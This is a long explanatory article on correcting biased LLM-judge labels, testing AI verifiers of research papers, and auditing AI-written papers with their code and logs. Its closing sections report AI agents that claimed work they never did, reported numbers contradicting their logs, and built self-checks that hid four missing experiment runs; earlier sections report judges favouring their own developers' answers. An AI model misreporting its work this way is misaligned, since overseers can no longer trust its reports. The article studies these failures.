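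In the earlier example of two chatbot versions, the behaviour was equally common in both, but the model raised more false alarms for the old version, which created a false gap of 3.6 points. If people label 250 transcripts from each version, the correction subtracts about 7 points from the old version's share and 3.4 from the new one's, which removes the false gap on average. Even with the best weights, the corrected gap still has a margin of error of about 4.2 points in either direction, compared with 0.6 points for the uncorrected gap.

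*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) shows a similar trade-off with real data. When the researchers reran a published regression with model labels, the coefficient for Republicans had the opposite sign from the one based on human labels. They then simulated labelling only 10% or 20% of the texts by hand and applying DSL. The corrected coefficients were close to the human benchmark for every model, but less precise.

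*Confidence-driven inference* reduces this loss by having people label more of the texts that the model is likely to have labelled wrongly. The model gives a confidence level with each label, and a second program uses these levels and the human labels collected so far to predict which of the model's labels are likely to be wrong. Every text keeps a known chance of selection, so the estimate can give less weight to the kinds of text that people labelled more often. The method also tunes how much weight the model's labels get, as PPI++ does.

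In the running example, a second model disagrees with the first on 12% of the transcripts, and these disputed transcripts contain about two thirds of the first model's errors. A simple random sample of 500 would include about 60 of them. Including about 170 in the 500 instead, and weighting the disputed and undisputed transcripts correctly, would reduce the standard error of the plain correction from 1.45 to about 1.2 points.

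None of these methods is best in every case. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared DSL with prediction-powered inference on a range of tasks. DSL often removed more bias and used the human labels more efficiently, but its performance varied more between datasets. Arawjo cites this inconsistency as one reason for building evalstats on prediction-powered inference.

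### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often measure how well an LLM judge agrees with people, report a respectable kappa, and then run their tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges that had various biases. For scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, and they fell to the normal 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

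This probably happens because random noise hides bias. A judge with very noisy scores agrees poorly with people, and its slight preference for one group is hard to detect. If the noise shrinks but the preference stays, agreement improves and the preference starts to look like a real difference between the groups.

Arawjo also gives an example using real scores for 860 essays by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between four topics (p = 0.47). Six LLM judges then scored the same essays. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which many reviewers would accept. But across all the essays, the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because they were too high for one topic and slightly too low for another.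 After the judges' scores were corrected with the 120 human scores from that sample, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, it led to a false finding 3.7% of the time. Using the 120 human scores alone led to false findings equally often, so the correction gave no extra protection against them. However, in simulated comparisons of three groups, corrected tests found real differences about 9 percentage points more often, on average, than tests on the human labels alone.

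Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the results however high the agreement is. If the judge matches people on all 30 items in a sample, the correction treats it as flawless, although its true error rate could still be 9%. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items per group to the human-labelled sample, one that the judge rates slightly too high and one that it rates slightly too low. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but stops the interval from being too narrow.

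#### Separate data for tuning

The correction needs different texts from those used to improve the prompt. Suppose a researcher reads the disagreements in the sample of 500 and edits the prompt until the false alarms there fall from 45 to 20. Much of this improvement comes from fitting the prompt to those transcripts, and in the whole corpus false alarms fall only from 4,500 to 4,000. The model now flags 16% of the corpus, but in the sample it overestimates the share by only 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points gives a corrected estimate of 14%, when the true share is 10%.

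Arawjo counts even informal adjustments, such as looking at a few disagreements and changing the wording, as cheating. The simplest safeguard is to set aside a random tuning sample before anyone looks at the data. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each group in a comparison, and evalstats reports no corrected results if there are fewer than 15. Along with the corrected result, a paper should report how the researchers drew the sample, the judge's exact version and prompt, ρ² for each group, and the effective sample size.

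### What the corrections cost

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to avoid the wrong conclusions in their experiment. How they combined the human and model labels mattered more than how they chose the model or the texts for people to label.

The obvious way to combine human and model labels is to use the human label wherever a text has one. This barely helped, as between 30% and 38% of the comparisons that showed no significant difference in the full set of human labels still came out as significant. In the running example, replacing 500 labels would reduce the flagged share only from 17% to 16.93%, because the errors in the other 49,500 labels would remain.

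Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced the false positive rate to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5% with the same number of human labels, and DSL also reduced it considerably. But both corrections missed many more real differences than uncorrected mixtures did, with detection rates up to 60 percentage points lower in some cases. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a method with a false positive rate of one third will also detect many real differences.

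More surprisingly, corrections did not reliably beat human labels alone. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, and no method that used a model did better on average. In theory, the weighted correction should never be worse than human labels alone, at least with a large enough sample.

Dataset size probably explains some of this. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, often far fewer, with human samples that covered up to 70% of them. By Arawjo's formula, if ρ² is 0.5 and people label 1,000 of 2,000 texts, the model's labels add the equivalent of only 333 human labels. In a corpus of 50,000 texts, they would add about 960. The experiment also used weaker models than today's, which should have a higher ρ². Its results are therefore a good reason to prefer human labels for small datasets, but they are weaker evidence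 about large corpora, where researchers most need a model.

Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference for claims of a new discovery. When missing a real effect would be worse than reporting a false one, as in a replication study, they recommend uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. The second recommendation is hard to accept, because a successful replication means little if the test finds a difference in a third of the cases where there is none. Uncorrected labels are more useful for deciding which comparisons need more human labels.

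### How many labels are enough?

Summarising a study that relabelled data from 14 political science papers with 15 models, Eddie Yang (2025) writes that correction methods such as DSL often produce larger standard errors, so researchers need 600 to 1,000 or more human labels to benefit without losing too much precision. With only 200 to 400 labels, corrections could increase the error, according to *Bias Correction Requires 600–1000 Ground Truth Samples*, a set of reading notes on the study.

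The number of labels needed depends on how biased the uncorrected result is, so that range is not a general minimum. In the example with the false gap of 3.6 points, the weighted correction has a smaller typical error than the raw comparison once people have labelled about 90 transcripts from each version. In the other example with two chatbot versions, the model's errors were equally common in both and shrank a true gap of 4 points to 2.8, a bias of only 1.2 points. People would have to label about 900 transcripts from each version before the correction had the smaller typical error.

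Correction also makes confidence intervals more reliable. The raw gap of 2.8 points has an interval so narrow that it excludes the true value of 4. According to the same reading notes, corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, up from 77% without correction. With 300 labels per version, the corrected estimate may be further off on average than the raw one, but its interval will show how uncertain it is.

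*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests having experts label 5 to 10% of the corpus. A percentage is a poor guide because precision depends mainly on the number of labels. Five percent of 50,000 transcripts is 2,500, which is enough for many purposes, but 5% of 2,000 is only 100.

It is better to choose the sample size based on the smallest difference that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting the true gap of 4 points, a researcher would need about 1,030 human labels per version without the model, or about 680 with the weighted correction. The model saves about a third of the human work, but 680 labels per version is still far more than the spot checks in most studies.

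### What can go wrong with the sample

All these corrections assume that researchers choose the texts for human labelling at random, with a known probability of choosing each text. Arawjo's simulations suggest that mild departures from random sampling do the least harm when a study compares the same items under different conditions.

The corrections also assume that the human labels are right. Suppose 10% of transcripts show the behaviour, but the human labellers find only 70% of those and wrongly flag 1% of the others. They will report a rate of 7.9%, and the corrected estimate will also be close to 7.9%, however many transcripts they label. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) describes the same problem in regressions. When people disagree about whether a television advertisement tells a story, for example, their labels are also noisy, and the correction pulls the estimated effect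 towards a value that is itself too small.

This is a reason to spend the budget on improving the labels before adding more. The typical error would be about 2.4 points with 500 labels from these readers, mostly because of the cases they miss, but about 1.6 points with 250 labels that are all correct. DSL assumes that people make no labelling errors. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends it to imperfect human labels, but the extension still requires some assumption about the errors people make.

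The third assumption is that the sample comes from the corpus the researcher wants to study. Researchers are often tempted to reuse human labels from an earlier project, which can violate this assumption. Suppose people labelled last year's transcripts and found the behaviour in 20% of them, while the model flagged 24%. This year the true share is 10% and the model flags 17%, with the same recall and specificity as before. Prediction-powered inference using last year's labels would subtract last year's 4-point excess from 17% and report 13%.

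Solving from recall and specificity would still give 10%, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer that method despite its lower precision. But the method fails if the model's recall or specificity changes. If specificity had risen from 90% to 94% because users now write more plainly, the model would flag 13.4% of this year's transcripts, and the formula, using last year's specificity, would put the true share at 4.9% instead of 10%.

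Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) note that a researcher who borrows labels from another sample has to choose what to assume is stable, because the possible assumptions are almost never compatible. In this example, recall and specificity stayed the same, but precision fell from 67% to 47% because the behaviour had become rarer. Labelling even 200 transcripts from the new corpus would help show which assumption is closer to the truth, and those labels could also be used in the correction.

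### When there is no single right label

Every correction so far treats the human label as the right answer. Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts have no right answer, even with a clear codebook. If people label an ambiguous text anyway, the correction treats whichever reading they happened to choose as the truth.

Their alternative is the range between the two extreme readings, whose ends they call *ambiguity-aware bounds*. It relies on disagreement between several capable models to show which texts are ambiguous. Suppose three models all label 4,500 of the 50,000 transcripts "yes" and 43,000 "no", but disagree about the other 2,500. However the disputed transcripts are settled, the share of "yes" transcripts will be between 9%, if they all count as "no", and 14%, if they all count as "yes".

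Labelling more transcripts narrows a confidence interval but not these bounds, because more labels can't settle a question that the codebook leaves open. If the researcher decides whether sarcastic remarks count, and this settles 2,000 of the 2,500 disputed transcripts, the distance between the bounds falls from 5 points to 1.

The bounds can be too wide or too narrow. A weak model widens them by disagreeing with the others about many clear transcripts, so researchers should use only models that can apply the codebook reliably. Errors that all the models share can also leave the true value outside the bounds. To guard against this, researchers can ask people to label a random sample of the transcripts on which the models agree, and use the errors they find to correct both ends of the range.

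## Can one model check another model's work?

People can label a few hundred transcripts in a week or two, but checking one research paper takes much longer than labeling one transcript. From January to April 2026, Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich used language models to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Paying specialists to review them all would have cost too much, so the project had models review them.

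### The case for automated checking

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests how reliable such checkers, or *verifiers*, are. It introduces CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a codebook of errors that a policy evaluation paper can contain. The verifiers read papers that each contain one planted error from the codebook, and each verifier is scored mainly on recall, the share of these errors that it reports.

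In early 2025, the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before they answer) found about 30% of errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year. Combining several models, mostly ones that anyone can download, was especially cost-effective.

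A study of clinical trials, led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, supports the same conclusion. It builds on an experiment published in 2008, in which 607 reviewers read articles without knowing that the researchers had planted methodological errors in them. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. Rust's team gave the articles to 15 models, which found between 53% and 96%, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne*. Claude Opus 5.5 came first.

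The old articles, and perhaps their errors, could have been in the models' training data. The team therefore added trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the 2026 trials, so memory can't explain its score.

*Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that the reviewers in the 2008 experiment spotted on average only about three of the nine major errors in each article. That result is less surprising given that they were doing ordinary peer review. A specialist paid to look for errors would probably have found more.

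King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, tried to make the comparison harder for AI by using reviews from well-paid experts that editors and authors had already judged to be unusually good. The AI reviews still did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in most blind comparisons, as did an AI judge. The editors' preference is more valuable evidence, since an AI judge may favor the way models write. But an editor can prefer a review without checking that its criticisms are correct.

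Automated checking also makes better use of human work. An expert who tests a verifier learns something about every paper it will check, not just the papers the expert rereads. Suppose experts reread 300 random papers that a verifier has passed and find nothing wrong. They can then be about 95% confident that at most 1% of the passed papers contain an error that they would have noticed, whether the verifier has passed 1,000 or 100,000.

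### What a recall of 99% leaves out

A verifier that reported every error in the codebook for every paper would have 100% recall but be useless. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision by having an expert judge whether the reported errors were real. They did this for Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, but not for the model that later reached 99% recall.

Precision matters because people have to sort the real errors from the false ones. If 1,000 papers contain two errors each, a verifier with 99% recall finds 1,980 of them. If it also reports three false errors per paper, its precision is about 40% and people have 4,980 reports to sort through. The list of 872 alleged errors in astrophysics papers left specialists with the same kind of work.

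Other tests of AI reviewers have had much worse results. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 papers from 20 leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of the reviews. One model did so for every paper, so its recommendation carried no information. When Hamroun planted one flaw in each paper, the models found between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

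Hamroun treats the harsh verdicts as false alarms, which is a bit unfair because published papers have real faults too. The low recall is a clearer failure. The models and the planted flaws differ between the studies, so it isn't clear why these models did so much worse than Opus 5.5 or Codex 5.6 Sol. But a journal that adopts AI review because of the 99% figure could easily end up with a rate closer to 17%.

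#### Several errors, and misleading confidence

The 99% figure comes from papers with a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott find that recall falls when a paper contains more than one, as AI-written papers may. Even a verifier with an independent 90% chance of finding each of four errors finds all four only 66% of the time. Running the verifier again after the author has corrected the reported errors should help, and is now cheap.

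They also find that the verifiers' confidence scores are poorly *calibrated*. If a verifier is well calibrated, 99% of the verdicts it gives with 99% confidence are right, and people need to read only the papers with low-confidence verdicts. Suppose a verifier passes 800 papers with 99% confidence each. If that figure is accurate, about 8 contain an error, which may be tolerable. If the verifier is right only 90% of the time, about 80 do, and the scores don't show which ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that confidence scores can't yet show when human review is unnecessary.

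#### Planted errors and natural ones

Recall on planted errors is also a poor guide to recall on the errors that authors really make, partly because nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that CRED is complete, and expect it to grow as the International Classification of Diseases has. Suppose that 1,000 natural errors include 700 of the types listed in CRED and 300 others. A verifier that finds 99% of the first group and 40% of the second finds 813 of the 1,000, or 81%, but would still score 99% on the benchmark.

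Natural errors can be harder to find than planted ones, even when they are on the list. Someone who plants an error usually changes one or two passages in a finished paper, and the rest of the paper may contradict the change. An author who misunderstands how a dataset records missing values will make the same mistake in the code, the tables and the text, so they will all agree with each other.

If a model writes a draft, looks for errors and corrects the ones it finds, the finished paper contains only the errors it couldn't detect. A verifier built on a similar model will probably miss most of them too. It could catch 99% of the errors in the drafts and almost none of those in the final papers.

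*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) uses papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, instead of planting errors. This is more realistic, but it only covers errors that somebody has already noticed. To find the others, experts would have to check a random sample of ordinary papers in depth, which is the expensive work that verifiers are supposed to replace.

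### Two judges with the same mistakes

Researchers often use a second model to check the first and treat agreement as reassurance. Whether it is reassuring depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. The columns below compare two scenarios for three LLM judges, each as accurate as the model in the running example. Each judge raises 4,500 false alarms in the 50,000 transcripts and misses 1,000 cases. In the first column, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, all three judges share 5,000 of their 5,500 errors (4,100 false alarms and 900 misses), and each makes the other 500 alone.

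| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of each judge | 89% | 89% |
| Raw agreement between two judges | 81% | 98% |
| Kappa between two judges | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Precision of a majority vote of three | 78% | 50% |

Half of the transcripts that the majority of judges in the second column flag are false alarms, even though their kappa of 0.93 makes these judges look far more trustworthy than those in the first column. Their agreement is high because they share mistakes. In the first column, the majority vote is much better than any single judge, although the judges seem unreliable. A very high kappa between two judges therefore means either that both are nearly always right or that they make the same mistakes, and only evidence from outside the two judges can show which.

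*SciIntBench* compared its two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with people as well as with each other. The judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, with a kappa of 0.942. Their kappas against the consensus of three people on 1,000 responses were lower, about 0.86 and 0.87. If the labels in that sample were about as mixed as in the full set, each judge disagreed with the human consensus on 8% or 9% of the responses. Since the judges disagreed with each other on less than 4%, they must have disagreed with the people on mostly the same responses.

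Where the judges agree with each other but disagree with the people, they may share a mistake, or they may share a correct reading that the people missed. Rereading those responses would settle it. Either way, the human audit supports the study's main result, because the judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other (pairwise kappas of 0.85 to 0.89). Models also refused 79% of the most openly improper requests and 28% of the most disguised ones, a gap that would be hard to explain with errors at this rate.

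*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, November 2026) reports a much worse result. The study tested how a chatbot's standing instructions change its answers to safe and unsafe requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds of behaviour, such as refusing, asking for clarification or offering safer help. In one category, it matched only 5 of 27 human labels. The exact confidence interval is 6% to 38%, so agreement would probably still be poor in a larger sample.

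The judge labelled every response three times, with differently worded instructions. If all three labels matched, or two matched and the third had low confidence, the matching label was kept. Other cases went to a panel of judges. This catches random errors, but a model that misunderstands a category will probably do so all three times, and then the response never reaches the panel.

The judge also saw only the response, not the request. Gupta and Tanwisuth withheld the request so that the judge could not infer which behaviour the instructions were meant to produce, which is a real danger. But without the request, cautious help and full compliance can look the same. *SciIntBench* used stronger judges and gave them a simpler decision, refusal or compliance, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

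### Favouritism

Errors that a judge shares with the model it is judging are a particular problem because the judge may reward them. More generally, judges may prefer their own answers. This preference is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers the highest scores might have written the best ones.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, and three trained people scored each answer too. A regression then explains each judge's scores by

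$$\text{judge's score} = \text{constant} + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own answer} + \lambda \times \text{same family}$$

where the last two variables are 1 if the judge wrote the answer, or if another model from the same developer's family did, and 0 otherwise. (The full version also allows for differences between the qualities that people scored, such as completeness and accuracy.) If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge when a rival wrote it and 0.65 when the judge did.

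GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models barely favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than they deserved.

Some of this may not be favouritism. The human scores were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, although that is partly because most answers got similar scores. In a regression, noise in an explanatory variable shrinks its coefficient. Suppose a judge is fair and its own answers really are 0.2 points better. If noise halves β, the regression attributes only 0.1 of the gap to quality and counts the other 0.1 as favouritism. Strong models would then appear to overrate their own answers and weak models to underrate theirs, which is roughly what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, also favoured its own answers, so noise is unlikely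 to explain all of the apparent favouritism.

The newer judges in *SciIntBench* showed very little favouritism towards models from their own developers. GPT-5.5 counted OpenAI's responses as refusals 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and Anthropic's responses 0.10 points more often. Refusing was the good outcome, so the difference of about 0.9 points is consistent with slight favouritism by one judge or both. It would matter only in a very close ranking. The task also required little subjective judgement, and favouritism could be larger when a judge scores style or overall quality.

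Gomenyuk (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the reviews in the clinical trial study. Anthropic made both graders and the winning model. The graders did not know who had written each review and had a fixed answer key, which should limit any favouritism. By their count, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% of the errors, so favouritism might affect the order of the top models but can't account for the gap between models and people.

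### Does the judge react to the right changes?

A judge can show no favouritism and give consistent ratings from one run to the next, yet still not measure what the researcher wants. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by editing texts. The judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit changes only the style, but change when a small edit alters the property the judge is supposed to rate.

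The property was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. An edit might harmlessly reorder the clauses, or it might overstate the claim by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins or a claim that the method substantially and consistently improves performance. Human annotators decided whether each edit made a claim overreach, so that no model was judging its own work.

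Seven judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose the cut-offs so that harmless edits rarely changed a verdict. At those cut-offs, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. All seven judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more cases than edits that made it more certain, by about 12 percentage points on average. This weakness is worrying in a checker of research papers, where changing "may" to "does" is a common fault.

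The 31.9% figure depends partly on the cut-offs. A more sensitive cut-off would catch more of the important changes, but harmless edits would also change more verdicts. Still, most earlier tests of judges covered only harmless edits, and a judge that gave every text the same verdict would get a perfect score on those tests.

Agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee sensitivity either. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets for testing judges. In MT-Bench, a popular set of paired chatbot answers, they matched 67.4% of the human votes, where guessing would match about half. A judge can therefore agree with people on such data by relying on surface features.

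Researchers can run a small version of this test on their own material. In the running example, a person could take 50 transcripts that show the behaviour, edit each as little as possible to remove it, and count how often the model's label changes. If the label changes in 40 of the 50, the true rate of change is probably between 66% and 90%. The test takes an afternoon and can reveal when a model's labels depend on the topic or tone of a conversation instead of the behaviour.

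### Rebuilding a text from its label

All of these tests need people, either to write reference labels or to decide what an edit changes. De Wynter (2025) points out that a labelled dataset may be too expensive or may not exist. Human labels also have problems. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, mentions fatigue, inconsistency and an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do the work.

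Hansen proposes a test that needs no human labels. If a label captures what a text is about, a model should be able to write something similar from the label alone. The test has four steps:

1. A model labels a passage *y*, for example a news article as "negative".
2. The model writes *N* new passages from the label. The prompt may also mention features of the original, such as its length and style.
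3. A program turns every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the average similarity between the original and the new passages:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{similarity}(y,\ \text{new passage}_i)$$

4. The researcher repeats the calculation many times with a passage written from the label in place of the original. This shows what scores to expect when the label is right. If the original's τ falls in the lowest 5% of these scores, the researcher rejects the label.

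Using the same model to label articles and write passages risks circularity, so Hansen adds two requirements. When the model labels a passage it wrote for a given label, it must return that label. Passages written for different labels must also be clearly different. Suppose a model labels everything negative but always writes positive passages. It would label a positive article negative, yet the passage it wrote for that label would still resemble the article. The second requirement catches this because the model's "positive" and "negative" passages would look alike.

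Hansen points out that if a model swaps positive and negative both when it writes texts and when it labels them, the mistakes cancel out and every check succeeds. Hansen considers this very unlikely, which seems right for sentiment.

A model can also pass these tests with the wrong definition of a label, as long as it applies that definition consistently. Suppose a researcher is studying peaceful protest, and the model counts riots as protests. It labels a report about smashed shop windows "protest" and includes smashed windows in some of the protest reports it writes. The new passages can resemble the original, the model can recover its own labels, and its "protest" and "no protest" passages can be clearly different, even though the label is wrong for the study. Passing shows that a label carries real information about the text and that the model uses it consistently, but not that the model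 and the researcher mean the same thing by it.

Correct labels can also fail. If a user makes one sarcastic remark in a 40-message conversation about tax returns, the label "contains sarcasm" is right, but nobody could rebuild the conversation from it. Hansen's definition is meant to exclude labels that have little to do with a text's overall character. That is reasonable for the sentiment of a news article, but it also excludes labels for many of the rare behaviours that researchers look for in long transcripts.

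Hansen presents the method as a practical alternative to human benchmarking, but it seems more useful as a screening step before it, since a model that can't recover its own labels is probably not worth testing against people. Larger and newer models meet the two requirements more often.

### Where the checking stops

If a model checks a paper, something else has to check the model, and that check needs checking too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott compare this with an old problem in economics, in which an employer who hires a monitor must also monitor the monitor. Adding more models doesn't end the regress, because they may share errors. It ends when a check doesn't depend on the judgment of a person or model, or when people decide to rely on their own judgment.

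They give the example of an AI-written paper which states that it used data from the US Census Bureau, ran a certain type of regression and found that a policy had an effect of 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. The parts of this claim need different checks:

| Part of the claim | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The data come from the Census Bureau | Comparing them with the Bureau's own file | Whether these data suit the question |
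| The estimate is 15 points (p = 0.02) | Running the code again | Whether the code does what the paper describes |
| The policy caused the change | Human judgement about what would have happened without it | Possibly a great deal |

A model can do much of this work without anyone having to trust it, because people can check many of its findings themselves. For example, they can run the code to confirm that it gives 5 points instead of 15, or search a transcript to confirm that a quotation is missing.

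Tests can be faulty themselves. *Verifying the Verifiers*, another paper by Hu, Shukla and Huang, points out that when an AI agent fails a programming test, the cause may be an ambiguous specification, a test that gives different results on different runs, or a broken computing environment. A passed test can also mislead. In an experiment described in *Verify the Verifier* (2026), researchers inserted 564 bugs into four components of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. Of these, 68 changed how the design behaved and were in parts that the tests exercised, but every test still passed.

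A language model then checked records of the passing tests for contradictions with the written specification. For 41 of the 68 bugs, the researchers confirmed a violation with a formal statement of what the chip must do. Each statement failed on the altered design, and software proved that it was true of the original. These 41 confirmations hold even if the language model is unreliable. The other 27 could be violations that the model missed or changes that the specification allows.

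An error reported by a verifier can come with evidence, such as a failed test, a line of code or a counterexample, which lets a person rule out a false alarm in a few minutes. There is no such evidence to inspect when the verifier finds nothing. Its precision is therefore much easier to check than its recall. Measuring recall still requires planting errors or having experts reread a random sample of the papers the verifier passed.

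Formal proof goes further than tests because it covers every case and a small, well-understood program can check each step. But someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A flawless proof can still prove the wrong statement, just as coders can perfectly apply a codebook that defines "protest" wrongly.

People have to judge the questions that no test, proof or record can settle, even though they are fallible checkers. Models can help by narrowing the question. Few people can certify a long proof, but many more can tell whether a particular counterexample refutes a particular step. However, a model can narrow the question in the wrong place, which may be why the raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment caught fewer of Gemini's mistakes when the model had divided up the questions for them.

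## What do checks of whole AI-written papers find?

The AI verifiers of economics papers looked for errors in the papers themselves, but many faults in AI-written research can't be detected that way. For example, a reader can't tell from the manuscript that an agent ran an experiment nine times but reported ten. A paper is also harder to spot-check than a set of labels because its parts depend on each other, so one wrong formula at the start of a physics paper can ruin every result after it. A single wrong label among 50,000 transcripts hardly matters. Several teams in 2026 therefore checked AI-written papers together with the code and logs behind them.

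### Fifteen open problems

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, and worth publishing if done well. The scientists proposed 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

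Nine AI agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition the follow-up had to meet. It had to submit a new paper with code and logs, and it had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it review its own work, for up to five rounds.

An LLM judge then graded the submissions against two rubrics. One covers integrity, for example whether the reported numbers match the logs and whether the code does what the paper describes. The other covers whether the submission is complete and meets the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

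| Agent | Submissions that passed every integrity criterion (of 15) | Submissions that passed at least 90% | Average share of integrity criteria passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 54–67% |

A submission fails if it misses a single criterion. But 104 submissions would have failed even with a 90% threshold, so most of the failures were not narrow. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent had never done in 68.

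Lee and colleagues also read the full working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but took the list of expected runs from the same script. The program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. A reviewer could have found the gap only by comparing the runs with the original plan.

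### Who wrote the rubrics, and how good was the judge?

The scientists described their problems in a few sentences, and Claude Opus 5 expanded these into task descriptions and rubrics. The scientists then went through the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. Some were cosmetic, but others fixed mistakes that would have spoiled the grading. One draft required a kind of gate count that the specified quantum software does not produce. Another would have allowed agents to use unconverged simulation data, whose energies and forces were unreliable. A third included a check on whether the agent had reported all its "seeds", and the scientist had to explain that this meant random-number seeds, not seed lasers.

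The edits show that a model can draft a plausible rubric that only a specialist would know is wrong, but not how many problems remained after editing. The scientists may also have anchored on the drafts and accepted criteria that they would not have written themselves.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times, and a criterion passed if at least three of the four verdicts were passes. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the original papers' authors three AI-written follow-ups each, without naming the agents. They then split the authors' comments into separate criticisms and compared these with the judge's verdicts.

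| What the scientist was commenting on | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether the follow-up met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Its main weaknesses, as a reviewer would see them | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Its quality and impact compared with the original | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The perfect score in the top row may not show that the judge can tell good work from bad, because every submission failed the rubric for its research direction. If the scientists' comments were also all negative, a judge that failed everything would have matched them too. None of the questions was about integrity, so this test doesn't directly support the figure of 114.

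The disagreements further down the table were often about how good an argument was. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. The judge rated the same passages as substantive because they included all the comparisons with earlier methods.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tested whether the 114 failures could be described as fabrication. They first looked at the judge's verdicts on individual criteria for the same submissions. Criteria on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and those on whether numbers could be traced failed 38%. Criteria designed to catch obvious cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, failed about 1% of the time. In a typical failure, an agent wrote that it had trained a model for 400 rounds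 when the logs showed 320.

They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's files, and could open other files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Meaning | Results |
|---|---|---:|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity described | 158 |
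| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |

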